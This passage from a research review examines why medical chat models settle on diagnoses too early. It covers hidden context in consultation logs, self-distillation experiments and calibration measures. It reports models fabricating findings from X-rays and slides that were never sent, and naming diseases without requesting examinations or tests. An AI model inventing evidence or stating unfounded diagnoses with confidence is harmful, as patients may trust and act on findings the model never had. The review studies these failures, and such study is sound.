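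The radiology studies counted references to unseen exams, though, and a model can stop making those without getting better at diagnosis. In Banerjee and colleagues' check of 33 studies, standard preference training nearly halved the lines citing earlier exams, but 64% of the reports contained a serious error both before and after. The closest measure of unfounded diagnoses is the count of unsupported medical conditions in the Llama summaries, which fell from 16 to 7 across 20 cases after cleaning. None of these studies measured whether the models sounded more certain than their accuracy justified.

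A missing scan also affects a report differently from how a missing examination affects a consultation. The report model still has the current X-ray, the main evidence for what is in the patient's chest now, whereas in the cough example the missing sound determines the diagnosis.

Patients are also less able than radiologists to catch the mistake. A radiologist editing a draft report can see from the patient's file that there is no earlier scan, but a patient reading a diagnosis in a chat may not know that a doctor would normally have listened to their chest first.

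Restoring the context is also harder for conversations. Kang and colleagues could add earlier X-rays because the datasets included them. A consultation log has no recording of the crackles, so a developer would need the doctor's examination notes, if any exist, or would have to rewrite the reply.

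## Experiments with a teacher that is shown the answer

In mathematics, researchers can control exactly what an expert knows that a learner doesn't. They can show one model the worked solution to a problem, hide it from another, and check whether the final answers are right. In 2026 many groups trained models this way, usually to improve their reasoning. Their experiments also show what a model learns by imitating a teacher that has seen more than it has.

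### One model with two inputs

Researchers call the method self-distillation because the teacher and the student start as the same model. Robert and Qader describe the teacher as "no stronger than the student, only better informed". In the on-policy version, only the student generates text. It attempts a problem and learns from the token probabilities of the informed teacher, a copy that also has the solution.

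A language model gives every token a score and then turns the scores into probabilities. With the standard loss, training changes a token's score in proportion to

$$p_T(v) - p_S(v)$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token $v$. Suppose the student has just taken a doubtful step and gives "wait" a probability of 20%. The teacher can see how the solution continues, so it gives "wait" only 2%. The difference is −0.18, and training makes the student less likely to stop and reconsider, even if reconsidering was the right thing to do.

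In a simpler version, the informed copy sees the solution and writes whole answers. Developers then fine-tune the student on those answers, with the solution removed from its input. This is behaviour cloning with hidden context, the closest match to training on a consultation log.

A doctor differs from a medical model in knowledge and skill, as well as in what the doctor heard through the stethoscope. A self-distillation teacher has the same knowledge and skill as its student, so any advantage must come from its input, which can differ in more than the solution. Hossain and colleagues measured what contributed to the gap between teacher and student in one such setup, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Switching the teacher to thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering, accounted for 55% of the gap. The wording around the solution accounted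 for 15%, and the solution itself for only 30%.

### What happens when the writer knows the solution

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, by Kim, Luo and colleagues, measures how seeing a solution changes what a model writes. The researchers chose 100 problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek could solve only some of the time, and had the model answer them with different amounts of help. They counted how often its answers used ten words that tend to mark doubt, including "wait", "maybe", "perhaps" and "check".

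| What the model could see | Correct | Tokens per answer | Uncertainty words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final write-up of a solution, without the reasoning before it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model had earlier written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution, including the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When shown the full solution, the model wrote less and also used fewer than 5 uncertainty words per 1,000 tokens, compared with about 14 without help.

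This is reasonable behaviour for a writer who knows the answer. To find out how training on such answers affects a model that must solve problems without seeing the solution, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct answers written without help and another on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view. They tested both copies on four sets of problems, including two years of the AIME, a competition for American high-school students.

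| Test | Before fine-tuning | After 800 unguided answers | After 800 solution-guided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.79% | 51.04% | 20.21% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.92% | 40.00% | 12.71% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.06% | 87.66% | 57.03% |
| MATH500 | 92.19% | 90.93% | 65.52% |

The two AIME exams each year have 15 questions each, so one question is worth 3.3 points. The drop on AIME 2024 equals about ten questions, far too many to be due to chance. A developer who checked the training answers for mistakes would have found none.

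On-policy training did similar damage. It lowered the DeepSeek model's AIME 2024 score by about 40% of its starting value, while reinforcement learning on the same problems raised it slightly. The loss was smaller when the teacher saw only the final write-up. A teacher that knows the answer can add words like "maybe" but has no real doubt to work through. Asking it to include as much uncertainty as possible raised the count of uncertainty words from 8.8 to 31.4, still far below 182.5, and the student still got much worse.

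One AIME problem asks for the number of ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits. Read as numbers, the two rows must add up to 999 and the three columns must add up to 99. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept checking its work and reached the right answer, 45. The self-distilled model worked out that the digits in each column must add up to 9, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000. It missed that the two totals also require the digits in the top row to add up to 8.

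### Length or lost doubt

The guided answers were about 2,000 tokens long and the unguided ones about 12,000, so the student may have done worse simply because it learned to stop early. Kim and colleagues addressed this by training the DeepSeek model with reinforcement learning, without a teacher or hidden solution, and penalising it whenever it used one of the ten uncertainty words, even in a correct attempt. The model's answers became shorter and its scores fell, as they had under self-distillation, though by less.

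Penalizing those words was enough to do harm. But the answers also got shorter, so it is unclear whether the harm came from expressing less doubt or from writing less. The two may be hard to separate, since "wait" often begins a check, and a model that drops the word may drop the check as well. A cleaner test would compare guided and unguided answers of the same length.

Self-distillation also lowered the average entropy of the model's token probabilities from 0.378 to 0.248, while reinforcement learning raised it to 0.401. When the model wrote with the solution in view, as the teacher does, its entropy was 0.218. The student's entropy therefore fell but stayed above its teacher's. This is consistent with the averaging argument, which says that the best student is at least as uncertain as its teacher, although these averages come from different texts and the training used a different divergence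 from the one in the proof. In Hossain and colleagues' runs with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, however, the student's entropy rose from 0.40 to 0.70.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) also attributes overconfidence to developers showing the teacher correct solutions and leaving out failed ones. The teacher therefore succeeds far more often than the student will. The DeepSeek model's accuracy, for example, rose from 30% to 98%. A student that learned to sound as sure as that teacher would still be wrong most of the time. A consultation log would have a similar bias if it included only visits that ended in a firm diagnosis.

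### How much the hidden solution is worth

Hossain and colleagues measured the value of the teacher's information directly. They took attempts that students had written during training, cut each off at five points between 10% and 90% of its length, and had the original model continue from each point. The table shows how often that model reached the right answer when the student's own attempt had failed.

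| Added to the prompt | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 77% | 67% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% |
| Solution with the final answer removed | 59% | 57% |
| Solution to a different problem | 32% | 37% |
| The teacher's prompt with no solution in it | 37% | 41% |
| Nothing (the student's own prompt) | 37% | 50% |

When the student's attempt had succeeded, seeing the solution raised the smaller model's accuracy only from 95% to 99%. But about 70% of the attempts used in training had failed, so most of the teacher's guidance relied on a solution the student couldn't see.

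The failed attempts include unfinished ones as well as wrong answers. Training cut off each attempt at 1,024 tokens, and about six in seven of the smaller model's failures hit that limit before finishing. Some of the teacher's advantage may therefore come from finishing in fewer tokens because it has been shown the answer.

The solution's advantage shrank from 40 percentage points in the smaller model to 17 in the larger one. Hossain and colleagues conclude that a stronger student needs the solution less, but that explains only part of the drop, because the student's success rate rose by 13 points while the informed teacher's fell by 10. The teacher's prompt also seems to have hurt the larger model's performance. Without the solution, that model succeeded 41% of the time with the teacher's prompt and 50% with the student's. The teacher's prompt turned on thinking mode, and the limit of 2,048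 new tokens may have cut the model's reasoning short. Compared with the same prompt without it, the solution added 40 points for the smaller model and 26 for the larger. Each model was also continuing its own failed attempts, and the larger model's may have come from harder problems. The gap probably does narrow with size, but two models are too few to say how fast.

### When an informed teacher helps

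Self-distillation had worked well in chemistry before Kim and colleagues tried it in mathematics, quickly making models more accurate while they wrote less. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry set had 2,400 questions of only six main types, and that the test questions came from the same types. They then varied the number of mathematics training problems from 1 to 512. With up to 128 problems, models trained by self-distillation soon scored well on those problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, self-distillation fell behind reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar competition problems, it made the model perform worse than before training.

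Doubt may therefore be unnecessary on familiar problems but useful on new ones. If the same is true in medicine, a developer who tested a model only on the kinds of complaint in its training log could miss the harm from losing that doubt.

The effect of self-distillation also depends on the type of model. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that it slightly improved two instruction-tuned models, which answer without reasoning at length first, from 55.3% to 55.9% and from 48.8% to 49.4%. But it lowered the average scores of all five thinking models they trained on a large set of mathematics problems, by 0.8 to 6.4 points.

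The paper's most useful comparison uses the same teacher throughout and changes only what it is shown. The student was Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Scores are averages over three competitions.

| Teacher | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B without the solution | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with the solution | 35.0% |
| A copy of the student with the solution | 30.8% |

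The student improved when its teacher, the larger model, saw only the problem, but got worse when the teacher also saw the solution. All the trained students practised on attempts of at most 4,096 tokens, so that limit can't explain why one improved and another got worse. This contrast is the strongest evidence in these experiments that hidden context harms the student.

The informed teacher also changed how the student reasoned. The student wrote "wait" 3.85 times per 1,000 tokens before training, 3.79 times after learning from the uninformed teacher and 2.54 times after learning from the informed one. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the informed teacher gave the student's word "but" about 1/300,000 of the probability the student had given it, so training on that score discourages a change of direction that did no harm.

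A teacher shown only the final answer harmed the student less than one shown the whole solution. The harm also depended on how long the student could think. When Kaur and colleagues limited answers to between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the trained students matched or beat the original models. With 32,000 tokens or more, they did no better and often did worse. Teachers shown the solution wrote short, correct answers, but their students learned to be brief more reliably than to be correct. Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the loss of words such as "wait" caused the lower scores.

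Other groups report gains from showing the teacher a full solution. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised the average competition score from 35.9% to 43.9% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 62.1% to 66.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model. For each competition, they used the best of the scores measured at eight points during training, which inflates the results. The student also practised with thinking mode off while the teacher had it on, so some of the gain may have come from learning the teacher's habits of longer reasoning rather than from the solution.

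Li, Xue and colleagues separated those two influences in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026). Across three sizes of Qwen3, training with mismatched modes raised the students' average score in thinking mode from 53.5% to 56.2%. The students still reached 55.4% when the teacher was not given the solution. With thinking mode on for both teacher and student, self-distillation lowered the score to 50.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from the teacher's way of reasoning. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) similarly puts the solution's own contribution at 1.3 points, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.4.

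An informed teacher can be much more useful when the student has a way to find the missing facts. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan trips and handle customer service. The teacher saw a list of the actions a stronger model had taken, such as finding a customer's ID from an email address and then opening the order. The student didn't see the list, but it could look up the customer itself. It learned which lookups to make, and the method outperformed standard training. Penaloza and colleagues also rewarded the teacher for succeeding while staying close to what the student might do, which discouraged steps that made sense only with the hidden list.

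### Removing what the student can't use

Several methods try to keep the useful part of the teacher's guidance and drop the part that depends on seeing the answer. Robert and Qader review one called Purified OPSD, which gives another copy of the model the answer but not the problem. That copy's predictions can't come from understanding the problem, so the method subtracts their influence from the teacher's signal. The student then keeps using uncertainty words about as often as before.

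AR-OPD, another method in their review, mixes two teachers. One sees the full solution and the other sees only the first half of the reasoning, without the answer. The student learns from

$$p_{\text{half}} + 0.6\,(p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{half}})$$

If the half-informed teacher assigns "wait" a probability of 10% and the fully informed one assigns it almost zero, the student's target is 4%. This protects only some of the student's doubt. *DemoPSD* (2026) instead adjusts the teacher's influence at each token, reducing it where the teacher's predictions differ greatly from the student's.

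Hossain and colleagues' method, OASIS, has the student make eight attempts at each problem and trains almost entirely on attempts that reached the right answer, where the solution gives the teacher little advantage. The teacher sees another of the student's attempts, usually a failed one, in place of the written solution. At 8 billion parameters, OASIS raised the average score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.1 for ordinary self-distillation. However, it requires the student to generate about sixteen times as much text.

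Instead of the full solution, Tian and colleagues showed the teacher a short hint, such as the name of a method or the kind of problem. The best hints gave higher scores than the full solution at 4 billion parameters (by 1.4 points) and 8 billion (by 1.6), but lower scores at 1.7 billion. In *Train Ahead, Distill Back* (2026), students scored highest, at 27.5, when the teacher was shown a correct attempt by the student itself. They scored 20.8 when it was shown the dataset's solution and 19.0 when it was shown only the final answer.

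Developers can't choose among these options just by measuring how far each one shifts the teacher's predictions. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports that showing the teacher the solution shifted its predictions in all twelve settings the paper covers, but larger shifts didn't reliably come with larger gains.

Consultation logs usually lack what each of these methods needs. Purified OPSD and AR-OPD need the hidden information itself, because they show it to one copy of the model and withhold it from another. OASIS needs a way to check which attempts were right. A log that contains only "This is pneumonia" includes neither the hidden information nor a way to check an attempt.

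### From mathematics to a consultation

A mathematics problem determines its solution, so more time or a larger model can help the student. In the cough example, the chance of crackles would still be 30% even if a model reasoned about the patient's message for 38,000 tokens. The narrowing gap between the two model sizes is therefore no reason to expect larger medical models to avoid the problem.

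The losses in accuracy don't carry over directly to the medical example either. The DeepSeek model's score fell by about 35 points on problems that take thousands of tokens of work. Diagnosing a cough from a short message takes far less calculation, and no amount of checking could have made the model right about more than 70% of the patients. A medical model trained on the log might lose little accuracy compared with the best possible guess and still lose the habit of asking for an examination.

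That habit is the most plausible link between the two settings. In mathematics, "wait" often leads to a check that the informed teacher doesn't need to make, just as the doctors in the log didn't need to ask a question or request an examination. But the mathematics experiments mostly counted words in the model's working, which users may never read. They didn't measure how certain the final answer sounded. They also used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

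Researchers could adapt the 800-answer experiment to medicine. They would give a model full case notes, including what the doctor heard, and have it write the doctor's replies. They would fine-tune one copy of the model on those replies, with the findings removed from the input, and another copy on replies of the same length that the model wrote from the complaint alone. They could then test both copies on new complaints and count how often each named a disease and how often it asked for someone to examine the patient.

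## Whether medical chat models conclude too early

Doctors use the term "premature closure" for settling on a diagnosis too early. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) defines it for language models as giving an answer or advice when it would be safer to ask for clarification, hold back, refuse or refer the case to someone else.

For the patient with the cough, "This is pneumonia" is premature. The model could instead ask whether it hurts to breathe in, or tell the patient to have someone listen to their chest. It could also give a conditional answer, such as "If a doctor hears crackling, this is probably pneumonia, and if your chest is clear, it's probably a cold."

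A premature diagnosis can still be correct. "This is a cold" was right for 700 of the 1,000 patients in the earlier calculation, but the model had no grounds for being certain about any of them. Asking a question too late doesn't correct this mistake. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives a low score to a model that asks for an essential fact too late to affect the decision, but gives credit for asking in time, even if the patient can't supply the answer.

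### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have directly tested whether missing context in consultation logs causes premature closure. A direct test would be to fine-tune copies of one model on the same logs, with and without the doctors' findings. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning on ordinary logs would provide weaker evidence, but nobody seems to have published that comparison either.

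Comparisons between finished medical and general models can't replace this test, because the models differ in size and in much of their training. Such comparisons also show no clear disadvantage for medical models. *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) reports that models tuned for medicine were no better at questioning patients than general models. Claude Sonnet 4, a general model, had the best score for covering the relevant information, at only 0.385 out of 1. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), every model diagnosed better in consultations where it had obtained enough information from the patient. The gain was smallest for a medical model, Baichuan-M2, and largest for a general one, DeepSeek-V3.

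Some developers also screen premature conclusions out of dialogues before training, which would hide any effect of the original conversations. The screening instructions in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), from Google's work on AMIE, list "Premature Diagnosis" as a fault to look for in a dialogue.

### Doctor models that repeat their questions

The closest published experiment compares models before and after fine-tuning on doctors' conversations, but it measures the quality of the models' questions. In *Format Inertia*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied pre-consultation, in which software interviews a patient before the doctor does. Forty licensed doctors held about 8,000 text interviews with simulated patients. Of these interviews, 69% had four to six turns, and only 111 reached twelve.

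The researchers fine-tuned small open models on these interviews and tested them on 100 new patient profiles. Each doctor model started with only the patient's age, sex, main complaint, and the duration and location of the symptoms. In one example, this information described a 45-year-old man with a persistent cough and weight loss. Another language model played the patient and had the full profile, including night sweats, a low-grade fever, crowded housing and the diagnosis, tuberculosis. The doctor model had to ask for the facts that pointed to tuberculosis.

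GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each question drew out new information that would help with a diagnosis.

| Fine-tuning data | Useful questions, Gemma-3 4B | Useful questions, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| 1,000 interviews of typical lengths | 82.4% | 74.6% |
| 8,000 interviews of typical lengths | 81.1% | 73.7% |
| 999 interviews, equal numbers of each length | 89.1% | 81.2% |

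Fine-tuning on typical interviews made the questions slightly less useful, and eight times as much data didn't help. The share of Gemma's replies in the required format rose from 36% to 96%. The fine-tuned models increasingly repeated themselves as an interview went on, while the original models didn't. Lim and colleagues call this format inertia. They also saw it in a Korean service that used their model. In one 15-turn interview, after the eighth turn, the model again asked when the symptoms had started and where the pain was, although the patient had already answered.

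The same thing happened in larger versions of Gemma. At 27 billion parameters, training on typical interviews lowered the share of useful questions from 88.4% to 85.3%, while training on the balanced set raised it to 90.1%. The balanced set also contained more complicated patients, who tend to need longer interviews, so length may not be the only reason it worked.

These results count against the simple claim that training on doctors' conversations makes models stop asking questions. After training on the balanced data, the models asked better questions than before. An older comparison in *An Automatic Evaluation Framework for Multi-turn Medical Consultations Capabilities* (2023) also counts against it. The general model Vicuna consulted worse than ChatGPT at first, but scored best on every dataset after fine-tuning on dialogues constructed for the purpose.

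But neither result contradicts the argument about hidden context, which implies that a model will ask what the experts asked. The doctors in Lim and colleagues' study were assigned to ask questions. They were also typing to software, so they had no patient to examine and probably knew little that the log left out. And the models' instructions required them to produce a question with two to five possible answers every time, so they could not give a diagnosis at any point.

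### Tests that reveal a case bit by bit

Other researchers have tested whether models ask for missing information by giving them part of a case and making them request the rest. An early example is *MediQ* (2024), in which a model questions a simulated patient before answering a multiple-choice question. The best system closed 51.2% of the gap between its accuracy with only the opening facts and with the full case. It had a separate step for judging whether it had enough information, which worked better than telling the model to ask or answer. With little information, models tended to choose the most common option, much as the cough model always answers "a cold" when set to give its most likely reply.

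Multiple-choice tests can make early answers look safer than they are, because they include the right diagnosis in a short list of options, which a patient typing a complaint into a chat doesn't provide. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tested a reasoning model from Alibaba on the MediQ cases without letting it ask questions. Across the three parts of the test, the model chose the right answer in at least two of four tries for 58% to 69% of the partial cases, compared with 86% to 91% of the full ones. A model that always answered immediately would therefore pass most of the test.

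Longer interviews don't necessarily lead to better diagnoses. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models quickly learned to ask relevant questions, but their diagnoses barely improved after a short interview because most further questions added little. The patient's wording also affected what the models asked. When a patient with little medical knowledge talked about eating too much salt, one model settled on vague stomach complaints. When a better-informed version of the same patient described rapid weight gain and swelling, it asked the key question about breathlessness when lying down. Doctor models can therefore ask weak questions even without the skewed training data that Lim and colleagues blame for format inertia.

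### Sequential diagnosis

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built a harder test from 304 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The player, a model or a doctor, starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals a finding only when the player asks for it, and makes up a plausible result if the published case didn't include that test. Another model judges the diagnosis, and the researchers add up what the visits and tests would have cost.

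| Who diagnosed | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with added structure | 81.9% | $4,735 |

The doctors had a median of 12 years' experience and averaged 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case. They worked only on the 56 most recent cases, while the figures for the models cover all 304. All were generalists, and they couldn't search the web, use a language model or consult a specialist. The comparison therefore understates what doctors achieve in practice. The journal also chooses cases for their difficulty.

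Models that spent more on tests were usually right more often. Nori and colleagues think the weaker models considered too few diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have separated them. But o3 ordered plenty of tests and sometimes still stuck to a wrong first diagnosis. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. The model suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431.

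The added structure makes one model play a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and another who watches the costs. In the hand sanitizer case, the panel asked the patient about sanitizer before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. So a model can stop considering other explanations while it's still collecting evidence, and counting its questions or tests wouldn't reveal this.

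This test probably understates how often models answer too soon in an ordinary chat. The basic instructions told every model to ask enough questions and order enough tests before diagnosing, and patients rarely include such instructions. None of the cases involved a healthy person, so the test also couldn't measure how often a model would diagnose a disease in someone who had none.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) includes a plainer example of premature closure. At each step, the model could request one piece of information or give its answer. It immediately diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia, without requesting any laboratory tests. A blood count would have shown signs of acute leukaemia, which the model missed.

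### A way to measure premature closure

Accuracy doesn't show whether a model had enough evidence for its diagnosis. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that would. Its dataset combines 1.3 million synthetic cases, about 68,000 emergency patients from a Boston hospital and 415 cases from published reports, many of them rare. The model under test receives only the main complaint and has to ask for everything else. The simulated patient picks its answers from sentences written in advance, so it can't invent symptoms during the conversation.

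In one example, a patient has had a headache for three weeks. The cause is giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness if untreated. One simulated examiner asks about symptoms that would point to the arteries, such as a tender scalp, pain when chewing and changes in vision, and gets the diagnosis right. Another also asks several questions, but they are about stress, screen time, water intake and family history, and it diagnoses a tension headache.

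Chouayfati and colleagues give each symptom $s$ that the model asks about a score of

$$\omega(s,d)\cdot\mathbf{1}[s \in S_d]$$

where $d$ is the true disease and $S_d$ is the set of symptoms it can cause. The weight $\omega$ runs from 1.0 for a symptom that every patient with the disease has to 0.1 for a very rare one. The second factor is 1 if the symptom belongs to the disease and 0 if it doesn't. A model closes prematurely if it diagnoses before its total reaches a set threshold. It can fail this test even if its diagnosis is right.

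The score measures only whether the model looked for signs of the true disease. A careful doctor also asks about symptoms that would suggest a different disease, and those questions can score zero. Chouayfati and colleagues have published the dataset and the measures but no results for any model, so MTDiag has not yet produced any rates of premature closure.

### Context seeking in HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench grades a model's replies to health conversations against criteria written by doctors. One of its seven themes, context seeking, covers asking for missing information. In *MedPsy* (2026), a medical model with 4 billion parameters scored 71.67 on context seeking and 74.00 overall. *MedPsy* used a different grading model than the usual one, so its scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's.

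*InclusionMed* (2026) reports newer figures for the strongest models, using a version of the test made up of doctors' own questions. It sorts the grading criteria into eight types. "Information gathering and clarification" was the weakest type for seven of the ten leading models, with a median score of 66.1%. GPT-6 Astra did best on it, with 74.2%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did worst, with 55.2%. This type isn't identical to HealthBench's context-seeking theme, and a doctor writing to a model may include more of the relevant facts than a patient would. Still, asking for missing information remains a relative weakness of most leading models in late 2026.

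OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compares replies from several models with replies doctors wrote to typical health conversations. The doctors had unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. A separate panel of doctors judged that GPT-5.5 Instant failed less often than the doctors who wrote replies to ask for needed context. OpenAI ran this evaluation on its own product and doesn't give the rates.

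If the result holds, filling in hidden context wouldn't remove every early answer from the training data. Doctors who had only the text, and as much time as they wanted, still sometimes failed to ask for more information.

### Other reasons to answer too soon

General chat models also answer too soon, even though they aren't built specifically from consultation logs. Handler and colleagues tested five leading models on two sets of medical exam questions after removing the correct option from each question. The models still picked one of the remaining options in 55% to 81% of the questions in one set and 53% to 82% in the other. On average, they also gave inappropriate answers to 30% of 861 HealthBench questions and 78% of 191 questions that doctors had written to provoke mistakes.

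Medical chat models may have learned to conclude too early from exam questions. An exam question contains everything needed to answer it, so a model trained on thousands of them never learns that a case can be incomplete. *MedClarify* (2026) observes that most medical language models are designed to turn a single case description into a diagnosis or a list of diagnoses. But patients don't write complete case descriptions. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks how to lower a laboratory value and mentions only later that their doctor called it genetic and said nothing could be done.

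But the exam results don't prove this explanation. Handler and colleagues removed an answer option and left the patient's details in place, so the models lacked a correct choice rather than a fact about the patient. The questions doctors wrote to trip up the models don't show how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. The 30% on HealthBench is the most relevant of these figures to a real chat.

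Another possibility is that developers reward models for being helpful, and graders prefer full answers. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that a model may express low confidence and still answer because its training favours responding. Better confidence estimates wouldn't fix this problem. The paper proposes testing models on pairs of cases, one with enough information and one without, and recording both how confident they are and whether they answer.

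Grading can create the same pressure. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) that longer replies have more chances to meet HealthBench's criteria, and it now subtracts about 3 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Before that correction, a developer could have raised the score by having the model cover every likely disease at length, while a short reply such as "Has anyone listened to your chest?" might have met only one or two criteria. No published study seems to have trained the same model with and without a reward for answering, so the size of this effect is unknown.

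Models also ask more when developers tell them to, which suggests that they can already spot some of the gaps. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a prompt that tells a model to identify missing facts that could change the answer, ask about them, state its assumptions and invent nothing about the patient. All four models given this prompt scored higher on the doctors' version of HealthBench. Handler and colleagues also reduced premature closure with safety instructions but didn't eliminate it. This evidence doesn't show whether the habit of concluding early came from exams, rewards or consultation logs, because an instruction could partly override it in each case.

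### Describing images that nobody sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to general models without the pictures. They tested 12 models, according to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*. On average, the models described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time, without any sign of doubt. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

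GPT-5 wrote a complete report on a nonexistent chest X-ray and described nothing abnormal. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, it described kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. Its answers fairly often described a normal image or gave no diagnosis, but overall they more often named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma. Those prompts falsely stated that an image was attached, which makes the mistake easier to understand, but the same thing could happen when a patient's upload fails.

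The models in this study are about a year old, and current ones may do better. The mistake was also less common in the companies' own chat apps than when researchers accessed the models directly, but stating that there was an attachment made it more common again.

When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on most kinds of question. They infer that the model answers more cautiously when it's told what is missing, and otherwise picks up hidden patterns in the wording. A patient who doesn't know that a doctor would normally listen to their chest can't tell the model that this examination is missing.

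One part of the study comes close to the missing experiment. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On new questions of the same kind, it beat every leading model that was given the images, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described the X-rays, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

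Fine-tuning without the deciding evidence therefore produced a model that wrote as though it had that evidence. Its high score shows how much a question's wording can reveal about its answer, as in the calculation where pain on breathing in pointed to crackles. A developer who checked only accuracy would have called the training a success. But the researchers didn't train a matching model with the images, or measure whether the original model would have objected that the images were missing. The questions were multiple-choice, so the model couldn't answer by asking for the X-ray.

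Asadi and colleagues suspect that models learn to ignore images because the text alone is often enough to predict the right answer. General models may also have learned this habit from hidden context. Their pretraining text probably includes many comments on photos and scans that aren't included with it, perhaps even replies from the public consultation websites. If so, their early answers wouldn't be evidence against the hidden-context explanation, because their much larger body of training text would also omit what the writers saw.

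Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by classifying the information a model fails to ask for. Doctors ask how long a fever has lasted, so the question appears in the log, but they listen to a chest without asking the patient about it, so the log omits that step. If hidden context is the cause, fine-tuning on logs should mostly reduce requests for examinations, not questions about the patient's history. If the cause is training on exam questions or rewards for answering, the model should neglect both, even before fine-tuning on logs.

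## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A model that names a disease too early does less harm if it sounds unsure, because the patient then has a reason to see a doctor.

### Three measures of confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by reading its token probabilities, recording the confidence it states in words or numbers, or giving it the same case many times and counting how often its answers agree. Hidden context should affect these measures differently.

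The cough model, which gives pneumonia a probability of 30% and a cold 70%, should have accurate token probabilities but overconfident wording. The size of that overconfidence is predictable. If doctors who state a diagnosis without hedging are right 95% of the time, readers used to doctors will expect the same accuracy from the model. The model should also give different diagnoses when asked the same question repeatedly.

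The theory gives less guidance about figures such as "I am 90% sure". Doctors rarely put a percentage on a diagnosis in a chat, so a model asked for a percentage has to draw on other training. Many studies use percentages anyway, because they are easier to compare with accuracy than phrases such as "most likely".

### Calibration error

The usual summary of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, write it as

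$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $n$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose a model makes ten diagnoses. It gives six of them a confidence of 90%, and three of those are right. It gives the other four a confidence of 60%, and three of those are right. Confidence is 40 percentage points too high in the first bin and 15 too low in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.30. Subtracting the overall accuracy (60%) from the average confidence (78%) would give only 0.18, because underconfidence in the second bin would offset part of the overconfidence in the first.

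The cough model's token probabilities have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But only 58% of its unhedged diagnoses are right, so their ECE is 0.42 if a reader takes each one as 100% certain.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model is more confident when it is right, so researchers also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

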